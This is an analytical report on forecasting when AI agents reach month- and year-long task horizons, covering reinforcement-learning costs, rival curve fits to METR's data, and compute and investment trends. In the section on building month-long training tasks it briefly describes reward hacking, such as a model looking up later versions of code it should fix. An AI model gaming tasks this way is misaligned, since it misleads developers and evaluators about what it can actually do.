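On these assumptions, training an agent on one month-long task costs about six times as much as paying a person $100 an hour to do it. The real cost may be lower, because prices fall and agents may learn to use fewer tokens. But 111 million tokens is only slightly above the range already under discussion. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, people are discussing training on problems that take between 1 million and 100 million tokens per answer. If horizons doubled every four months, a company would need to increase its computing eightfold each year to keep the number of attempts constant.

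Long tasks also slow training down because each update of the model has to wait for results. An agent working at four times human speed needs 42 hours for a month-long task. If each update takes that long, 200 sequential updates would take 350 days, and running more copies in parallel wouldn't shorten that. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, describes the same problem at a smaller scale. Its tasks could take more than 12 hours, which made it infeasible to train on complete attempts.

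Training becomes much less efficient if the tasks are far beyond the agent's ability. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each right with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a single reward at the end, the useful part of each update shrinks relative to the noise in proportion to p^(n/2), so the number of attempts needed for an equally reliable update grows as 1/pⁿ. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes a 10-step task 35% of the time, a 50-step task 0.5% of the time and a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

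Companies can avoid most of this exponential penalty by choosing tasks near the edge of what the agent can do. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI in early 2026. They heard that a useful task has a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and that a company might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. If training tasks lengthen only as fast as the agent's time horizon, its success rate on them stays about the same. Companies still face the steady fall shown in the table, where each doubling of task length halves the feedback per token.

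Researchers have also found ways to get more feedback out of long tasks:

- Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked school maths problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. They trained a small model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its success on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, whereas training only on five-problem chains with the same computing left it at 1.5%.
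- Fu and colleagues gave partial credit. They took one worked solution per task, listed its intermediate results and rewarded the model for each one it reached. On synthetic maths problems with 16 steps, this raised success to 42%, against 8% with a single reward at the end. With 24 steps it was 19% against 9%.
- *KLong* describes stopping attempts at a time limit, which gradually lengthens during training, and having another model score the unfinished code against a rubric.
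- Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, start the agent close to the end of a successful example and move the starting point backwards as it improves.

These methods weaken the argument considerably, but most of them need something that long projects often lack, such as a worked solution or a list of milestones. Fu and colleagues used small models and called for tests on longer work such as agentic coding. Their method lost much of its effect between 16 and 24 steps.

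Ord's comparison with pre-training has limits. He points out that the bit count is only a ceiling on what a model could learn, and that much pre-training text teaches it little of value. A fixed inefficiency also wouldn't slow growth. If reinforcement learning always needed a million times as much computing, it would reach each level later but progress at the same pace. Growth slows only if the inefficiency worsens, so the halving with each doubling of task length matters more than the factor of a million.

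### Building month-long training tasks

A training task needs instructions, a working environment such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and a reliable grader. According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and $20,000 is rare. A month-long task would cost more, since someone should solve it at least once to prove that it's possible. At $100 an hour, a month of that person's work would cost $16,700.

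Large companies can afford this. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, enough to pay for about 60,000 such solutions. Erdil and colleagues argue that companies should spend more on a task when they spend more on computing to train on it, because a poor task wastes that computing. Their company sells training tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. By their reasoning, $16,700 is cheap for a task that uses $107,000 of computing in one training run.

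Finding and managing the people would be harder. Sixty thousand work-months is a year's work for 5,000 skilled people. One founder told Barber and Denain that it isn't hard to find experts, but it is hard to manage them and check their work. Most interviewees worried about reward hacking, a kind of cheating that also distorts METR's measurements. For example, a model might look up later versions of the code it is supposed to fix. A month-long task probably offers many more ways to cheat than an hour-long one, and each takes time to find and close.

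AI could help build the tasks, and a simple program can already chain short problems into long ones. But Erdil and colleagues warn that automatically generated tasks are less varied and give weaker feedback. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about buggy, AI-written copies of websites that were useless for training.

Companies would need fewer month-long training tasks if agents could transfer what they learn on shorter ones. Motwani and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Training on single problems helped the model solve single problems but barely changed its success on chains of five (3.6% before, 3.9% after). But training on chains of up to three raised its success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Skills carried over to slightly longer tasks but not to much longer ones. That may be enough to keep the trend going, because agents trained on week-long tasks, for example,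 would only need to manage two-week ones for the next doubling. The model was small and the chains were artificial, so these results are only suggestive for software projects.

### Work that is hard to specify or check

Long projects may also pose a different kind of difficulty, because they depend on choosing goals, judging half-finished work and getting other people to agree. David Rein told the AXRP podcast that much of the challenge in real work is working out what to do. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and the ratings helped predict failure even after accounting for task length. But one of Rein's colleagues wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, because a program scores them all.

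Even simple chains of problems test something that single problems don't. Before training, the model in Motwani and colleagues' experiment solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. The paper attributes the gap to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. After training on chains, the model solved 59%, compared with the 74% then expected if errors were independent. The gap more than halved, so the model could learn at least part of the missing skill.

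Choosing goals and judging unfinished work are harder to train because they are harder to grade. For example, a well-designed program and a much worse one can pass the same software tests. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which work best in programming and mathematics and may help less elsewhere. He didn't measure how much the tools contributed. Ord expects a similar pattern because he thinks reinforcement learning makes models very good at what they practise but improves their other skills less than pre-training did.

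Companies are working on this. Barber and Denain report growing interest in training on conversations with users, on several goals at once and on complete office workflows, and language models already do some of the grading by following a rubric. It is unclear whether a rubric can capture good judgement over a month-long task.

If this argument is right, METR's measured trend might not slow. An agent could reach a month-long horizon on fully specified, automatically scored tasks and still be poor at running month-long projects. The slowdown would instead appear as a widening gap between benchmark horizons and useful work, or as a drop in measured horizons when METR adds messier tasks.

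### Gains that happen only once

Time horizons have doubled more than twice as fast for models since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. At about the time the speed-up began, companies started using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, growth could slow once companies have used up the easy gains.

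*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, Ord estimated that raising a model's score from 20% to 80% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, takes either about 100 times as much computing for the model to think with or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

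Companies could afford such increases because reinforcement learning initially used almost no computing. Suppose it uses 1% as much computing as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 2 times. A third raises it to 11 times, which is 5.5 times the previous total. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI had already reached the point where the two kinds of training cost the same and that its main competitors were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

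GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 11 times GPT-5's, or three and a half doublings. That doesn't refute Ord's estimate, which allowed for another 10- or 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning. His estimate and the LessWrong forecast that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027 both assume the same limit on reinforcement learning, and it is too early to test either one.

In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Ord's main estimate comes from a few charts about competition mathematics, which may be a poor guide to agents that write software. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Rein told AXRP that METR first saw the four-month doubling time in December 2024, using only that year's models. Reasoning models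 were just appearing then, so something else probably contributed to the faster growth.

When one source of one-off gains runs out, another can also replace it. According to Ord, companies increased pre-training compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4 but have made little progress in scaling it since. Horizons kept growing because reinforcement learning took over as a source of gains. Another replacement isn't guaranteed, but METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

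### The trend so far

Between February 2025 and September 2026, the best horizon grew past one hour, one working day and two working days to about a work-week, with no visible slowdown. In April 2026, Lee still expected agents to reach week-long tasks some time in 2027, assuming a doubling time of six or seven months.

Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks should have cut the feedback per token about 40-fold, by the reasoning behind the table. Growth didn't slow, so companies must have made up for the loss with more computing, better methods or skills that transferred from shorter tasks. This is good evidence that neither sparse rewards nor scarce training tasks impose a hard limit at a day or a week. It is weaker evidence about one-off gains, because companies were still scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base for much of the period. It provides little evidence about judgement,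 which most of METR's tasks leave out.

Exponential growth eventually stops. Marcus makes this point by comparing people who extend the trend to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and predicts that it will weigh a trillion pounds by college. But the comparison doesn't show when growth in time horizons will stop, and a work-month is only two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

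### What a slowdown would look like

A gentle slowdown would hardly delay month-long tasks. If the time horizon starts at 40 hours and first doubles in four months, it reaches a work-month in 8.2 months at a steady pace, 8.7 months if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and 9.1 months if each takes 20% longer. The delay is much larger for work-year tasks, which take 23 months to reach at a steady pace, 29 months with 10% lengthening and 36 months with 20%.

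A sudden return to the old doubling time of seven months would matter sooner. The table compares it with continued doubling every four months.

| Months after September 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 113 hours | 72 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 | 320 hours | 131 hours | 2.4 |
| 18 | 905 hours | 238 hours | 3.8 |

For the models with the longest horizons on METR's original suite, the upper end of the confidence interval was three to five times the estimated horizon. Researchers therefore couldn't detect the slowdown from a single new model for about 18 months. They could detect it sooner from several models, perhaps by autumn 2027, because errors the models share don't change the slope of the trend.

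The cause of a slowdown would affect which measurements changed first. If sparse rewards or a shortage of long training tasks caused it, agents would keep improving on hour-long tasks while stalling on week-long ones. Success would fall more steeply with task length, and the 80% horizon would move closer to the 50% horizon. For example, if β, which measures this steepness, rose from 0.86 to 1.2, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon instead of five. The Epoch Capabilities Index would keep rising at its usual pace, but each doubling of the horizon would correspond to a larger increase in the index.

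If one-off gains ran out, growth in the index and the time horizon should slow together, on short tasks as well as long ones. We would probably see the slowdown in the index first, because measuring the index doesn't require tasks that take people weeks.

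## What can the existing data say about the shape of the curve?

METR's measurements show that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. They don't show whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising. Curves of different shapes fit the measurements about equally well, but their forecasts differ by ten months for when agents will reach month-long tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. One curve that fits well almost never reaches a one-month horizon.

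### Four curves through the same points

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, compares the shapes most directly. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as exam questions, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes people. Moss then fitted four possible shapes for the growth of ability over time to results from METR's enlarged suite, with models up to GPT-5.2.

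| Shape of the horizon's growth | Month-long tasks, 50% success | 95% interval | Tasks of 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law, free to speed up or slow down | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | – | almost never |

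Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to rank the curves. The power law allowed for either acceleration or slowdown, and the fit showed acceleration, so the data don't support a slowdown of that form. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. Fitting the data barely changed the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumptions, so the measurements contain almost no information about it.

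These dates look later than those in earlier sections because Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a work-month of 167. The exponential doubles every 4.3 months, so if it reached only 167 hours in September 2028, it would have been at about 44 minutes in November 2025, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at over five hours. If it instead reaches 730 hours in September 2028, it reaches a work-month about nine months earlier, around December 2027. That is close to the September 2027 date that *The Customer Is the Builder* gets from models since 2023.

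A METR researcher commented that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still couldn't distinguish between the four shapes, though adding them produced a visible kink in the trend that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate who extended Moss's analysis, fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, and this version received 64% of the weight, against 36% for a single line. Korenblit called this a lean and not a clear win.

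GPT-6 Astra came out after these fits. Moss's exponential gives a horizon of about 15 hours for September 2026, and Astra's horizon of 40 hours is almost three times that. Claude Opus 4.5 was only 1.7 times above the same line when it came out. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because Astra's figure comes from a different task suite and the increase from 1.7 to almost three times is smaller than the uncertainty in either measurement.

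### METR's 10,000 perturbations

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, tested how far noise in their data could move the date of month-long AI. They changed the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend each time and recorded when it reached 167 hours. They repeated this for each source of noise:

- For the choice of tasks, they redrew the set at random, because the suite is small and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.
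- For luck in the agents' attempts, they redrew the runs.
- For the choice of models, they redrew the list of models.
- For the method, they tried ten combinations of settings, which changed how much weight groups of similar tasks got and how strongly the fit smoothed each model's success curve.
- For the human times, they multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the measured spread between workers.

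Combining all of these gave a central date of late 2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. Most of the spread came from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. A later version of the paper moved the central date to mid-2029.

All 10,000 fits were exponentials, so random variation in the data could alter the line's slope or position but couldn't make it curve. The two-year interval therefore shows how uncertain the date is if growth is exponential and continues at its past rate.

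Even among exponential fits, the choice of starting year affected the forecast date about as much as all the noise combined. Fitting only models from 2024 and 2025 made the date about two years earlier.

The random factors for human times were also independent from task to task, so many of them cancelled out. An error that grows with task length, like the biased time estimates discussed earlier, wouldn't cancel. METR found a small error of this kind in its own method. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a smoothing mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and that fixing it lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. If a 20% cut applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and none to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time between them would rise from 3.7 months to 4.3, and part of the apparent acceleration would have come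 from the smoothing mistake.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the 2025 paper, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Hilton's case against superexponential fits

Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Jacob Hilton, a former mathematician at the AI safety organisation ARC, argued in his series of posts *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that forecasters should give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements no more than about 5% weight. He thought a superexponential trend was fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but that the measurements from 2019 to 2025 provide almost no evidence about when that will happen or how strong the trend will be.

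Hilton attributed the steeper trend of the most recent year to the temporary boost from reinforcement learning described in the previous section. Another technique might bring another boost, but the size of this one doesn't indicate how often new ones arrive. He also argued that any measure with this many inputs will fluctuate around its trend by chance. Forecasters who extrapolate the latest fluctuation as a steady acceleration will usually be wrong.

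Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. He started from the same fall in feedback that Ord uses to argue for a slowdown, and concluded that each doubling of the horizon should take about twice as much training compute. Training compute has grown exponentially, so horizons should too. In his view, growing budgets and better algorithms have so far been enough to meet the compute requirement for each doubling.

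A member of the AI Futures Project replied that they mostly agreed with Hilton about the data. The project uses a superexponential curve mainly for conceptual reasons, and the commenter thought current measurements hardly distinguish it from an exponential. But the commenter disagreed with Hilton about skills, finding it extremely unintuitive that going from one-million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks should take as much computing and algorithmic progress as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks.

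Hilton had compared this to chess, where the same reasoning would predict that a program needs fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. He said this hasn't happened. The commenter thought 3400 was too high for the comparison because it is far above any human player's rating. In their view, an AI that can do million-year tasks is about as good as the best people, so reaching ten million years would be like going from 2799.99 to 2799.991, where 2800 is roughly the top human rating.

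The two sides agree that the data can't settle their dispute. They have different intuitions about tasks that no person has ever done, and no measurement at horizons of hours or days bears directly on those intuitions. Fitting METR's chart shouldn't make the AI Futures Project's superexponential curve more credible, because an exponential fits about as well.

Hilton also suggested forecasting by extending an exponential, using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five years ahead. The one-year version has done fairly well. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling every 104 days among the 2024 models. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives about 31 hours, compared with 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Using the full series' seven-month doubling time instead gives about eight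 hours. Hilton gave no date for the end of the boost from reinforcement learning, but it has lasted longer than a reader of his post might have expected.

One of his arguments has since weakened. He thought AI was contributing too little to AI research to affect the trend, but METR now guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Hilton has also raised a possible counterexample himself. He quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who observed that the time humans need for the mathematics problems AI could solve had grown about tenfold a year: five seconds for grade-school problems, a minute for harder school competition problems, ten minutes for the qualifying exam of the American olympiad and about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Based on that trend, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with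 a million-dollar reward, perhaps in 2028. He says it happened much sooner.

Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming faster-than-exponential growth in mathematics horizons would be substantial evidence against his own argument. Such a study would need to account for the computing spent on each attempt and for selection, since people hear about the open problems that AI solves and not about the many it fails. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability hasn't accelerated over the period. A commenter who dated the same milestones at a fixed success rate of about 83% put the school competition problems in September 2024, the qualifying exam in December 2024 and the olympiad in July 2025. On those dates, the first tenfold step took three months and the next took seven, which doesn't look like acceleration.

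### When a minute is not a minute

All these fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Their method, item-response theory, is used in many standardised tests and is related to Moss's approach. They then fitted a spline, a flexible smooth curve, to show how difficulty rises with human time.

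The curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

To test the curve, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted the results on each part using a curve fitted to the other four. Their method scored better than the standard straight-line method on all 12 accuracy measures they computed. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the reanalysis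 gives no reason to revise the recent figures.

If difficulty rises slowly with human time over some range, horizons can appear to accelerate there even when AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every four months, and that this normally doubles its horizon. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. If difficulty rose only a third as fast as usual with human time over that range, the same step would take about four and a half months, and forecasters would see the doubling time fall sharply. If difficulty rose three times as fast as usual, the step would take more than three years and look like a plateau.

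METR's usual method partly hides such effects, because it assumes a straight line and uses each model's results on all tasks to place it. When Nguyen and Fithian put their ability scores on METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore show the steady growth of an underlying ability better than it shows the length of tasks models can do. The method would hide a flat stretch among the longest tasks less well, because that stretch would cover all the newest results and leave few others to average it out.

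Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth that METR observed, but they point out that nothing guarantees the straight-line relationship beyond about a day. They draw a hypothetical curve that goes flat and then steep at longer lengths. The argument that longer tasks need fewer new skills predicts this kind of flattening, with difficulty rising less and less as tasks lengthen. There is little sign of it so far, since the fitted curve is nearly straight from 30 minutes to the longest tasks. But the suite has few long tasks, and the argument is mainly about tasks much longer than any in the suite.

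METR has seen an error in human times distort a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects with people's estimates of how long each takes. On these tasks, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. They traced the difference to time estimates that were too short for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short and later growth look too fast.

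### Testing an old trend on new models

Forecasters can also test a shape by fitting it to old data and checking it against later models. *The Customer Is the Builder* fitted an exponential to the leading models of 2023 and 2024. All eight leading models after that had longer time horizons than the exponential predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6.

The eight misses, all in the same direction, are not independent tests. Every comparison depends on the same tasks and the same fitted slope, so one error in the slope would throw off all eight predictions in the same direction. The misses are strong evidence only that the 2023–24 trend was slower than the growth that followed.

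That counts against a single exponential at the old pace, but either a one-time increase in the growth rate or continuing acceleration would produce it. After a one-time increase, the gap between the line and the models would widen at a constant rate, while under continuing acceleration it would widen slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the gap reached 1.8 doublings after 14 months, about the span of the later models. Halfway through, it would have been 0.9 doublings after a one-time increase and about 0.45 if the growth rate had risen steadily. Those gaps differ by a factor of 1.4 in the horizon, while METR's intervals for individual models extend by a factor of about two in each direction.

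The paper's newer line, fitted to models since 2023, has missed by less. When GPT-6 Astra was released, the line was at about 23 hours and the model's time horizon was 40 hours, 1.7 times as long. The paper doesn't present the backtest as evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

### What forecasters add themselves

A doubling time much longer than seven months is hard to reconcile with any part of METR's series, and analyses that allow the pace to change mostly find faster growth since about 2024. The rest of a forecast of long horizons depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each shape, and people who know the data well choose very different weights. Hilton would give a superexponential fit to the measurements at most about 5%, while Lifland gives superexponential growth 90%. These numbers are not quite comparable, since Lifland's also reflects his conceptual arguments.

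Moss's dates show how much this choice matters. Without any new measurements, raising the quadratic curve's weight from 5% to 90%, with the rest on the exponential, brings the average date for month-long tasks forward by about eight months. It brings the average date for 125-year tasks, the length Moss uses as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, forward by more than two years.

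The S-curve is the hardest shape to rule out, because a forecaster can always fit one whose ceiling lies just above the newest model's horizon. Moss's S-curve flattened before reaching a month, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon makes a low ceiling less likely. Until growth begins to slow, the data can only show that any ceiling is higher than the horizons already measured.

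## How far do the forecasts depend on growth in compute and investment?

Forecasts of month-long tasks depend less on compute than they did a year ago. Compute means the calculations companies pay for to train models, run experiments and serve customers. On current trends, agents reach a time horizon of one work-month in 2027, before the slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI's spending projections implied for about 2028. Forecasts of year-long tasks depend more on compute growth. If it halved in 2028, agents would reach that horizon between seven months and two years later. Both estimates assume that horizons follow compute closely, which forecasters dispute.

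### Tying the horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most explicit account of the link between compute and time horizons. They observe that from 2019 to 2025, time horizons and the compute that companies used for research and development both grew exponentially. For OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

In their model, an agent's horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

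growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithms)

Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also use compute. Good ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more experiments to keep algorithms improving at a steady percentage rate. After a few months of adjustment, algorithms improve at r times the growth rate of experimental compute, where r measures how well extra experiments pay off. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate g, and

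growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, so the ratio between their growth rates was constant too. If this ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With these values, each doubling of compute brings about 0.9 doublings of the horizon. If compute quadruples every year, horizons double about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If compute only doubles every year, horizons double about every 14 months.

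The model leaves out research labour because it assumes that compute is what limits progress. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

Adding human researchers to the model reduces the effect of slower compute growth only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep horizons on trend. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply that much labour, so the result depends heavily on leaving them out of the model.

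The claim that growth in compute drives growth in time horizons comes from assumptions about how research works. The two trends don't prove it, because staff and revenue also grew roughly exponentially over the period, and a model built on either could fit as well.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models that use the same algorithms but differ in size, within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated most horizons from scores on other benchmarks. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

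The results came close to this over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, though the trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. A curve that bends downwards explained 97%.

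A downward bend in the trend would mean that each further doubling of compute adds less to the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues found that assuming such a bend lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. GPT-6 Astra has since reached a time horizon of about a work-week, so the forecast with the bend already looks too pessimistic.

The test compares AI models of different sizes and shows that more training compute lengthens horizons when algorithms stay the same. It provides no evidence for the forecasting model's assumption that algorithms improve in step with experimental compute, which accounts for about half of the predicted effect of a slowdown. The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement is also very uncertain, at about 3.5-fold a year with an interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

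### A slowdown that begins in 2028

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This would delay month-long tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and month-long tasks at 80% success by seven years relative to the trend. The delay is longer at 80% success because that horizon is shorter, so more of its growth falls after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and offer an online calculator for trying other compute paths.

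Those dates are based on the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about eight hours. It then halves the growth rate of horizons from January 2028.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | With the slowdown | Doubling every 7 months | With the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-month, 50% success | May 2027 | unchanged | November 2027 | unchanged |
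| Work-month, 80% success | February 2028 | April 2028 | March 2029 | June 2030 |
| Work-year, 50% success | July 2028 | February 2029 | December 2029 | December 2031 |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time remaining when the slowdown begins, so the delay equals that remaining time. At the faster pace, agents in 2028 would need less than seven more months to reach a time horizon of one work-year, and the slowdown would add the same amount again. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found implies a sharper slowdown, to perhaps a quarter of the old growth rate, which would triple the delays in the table.

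### Money, power and chips in late 2026

Spending on data centres has so far sped up. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, about a third each year, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Projections put their total for 2026 above $800 billion. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that the same companies without Oracle spent $208.7 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

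Spending can't keep doubling for long. Two more doublings would bring it to $3.2 trillion in 2028. The 2026 total exceeds the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, so more of the money has to come from leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements raise debt and leave investors exposed if chips become obsolete or projects run late.

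His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much growth could slow. He expects American data-centre projects to require about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. Subtracting about $1.2 trillion for the first two years leaves about $9 trillion for the other six, which fits spending that grows by about 19% a year from $800 billion. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year (an illustrative figure), compute purchases would grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in 2026. That is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, as in the table, and on this smooth path the slowdown would start in 2027. The comparison is crude because the five companies also build outside the United States, developers will announce more projects, and a single AI company can outgrow the total by taking a larger share of it.

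Growth in compute also depends on physical infrastructure and chip supply. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion and expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. He considers reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. Westenberg notes that Amazon's cloud division raised its hourly price for Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. Old chips normally get cheaper, so the rise suggests that chip supply currently limits how much compute companies can use.

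Continued investment depends on revenue. Infobae's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, estimates that AI needs about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a conventional return. That is almost a tenth of what workers in the rich countries of the OECD earn today.

If recent revenue growth lasted, it would be more than enough for the AI industry to reach $3 trillion in revenue in 2030. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. If the industry earned $100 billion in 2026, it would need to grow 2.3-fold a year to reach $3 trillion. But companies would have to sustain that growth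 while taking over work worth trillions of dollars, and investors have had doubts. By mid-November, Nvidia's shares were about 30% below their recent peak. CoreWeave, which borrows to run data centres, had lost two thirds of its value since May before rising 25% in a day on strong results.

Based on these figures, growth in compute will probably slow before 2030, and could slow in 2027 or 2028 if revenue is lower than expected. The figures are not enough to give a firm date.

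### Did extra compute cause the recent acceleration?

METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which implies that horizons don't depend on training compute alone. But companies also use compute for experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues count, and for running the agents that help with research.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that Anthropic's coding, experiment design and data generation all run on inference compute, the compute used to run finished models. Every leading company has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's comparison period. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much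 of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains how both causes could operate at once. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for the tests. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour and compute stays the same, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast.

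In that example, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If the same split applied to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, AI's own share would be 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that this share is below half. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, though, because the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI hadn't made it worth buying.

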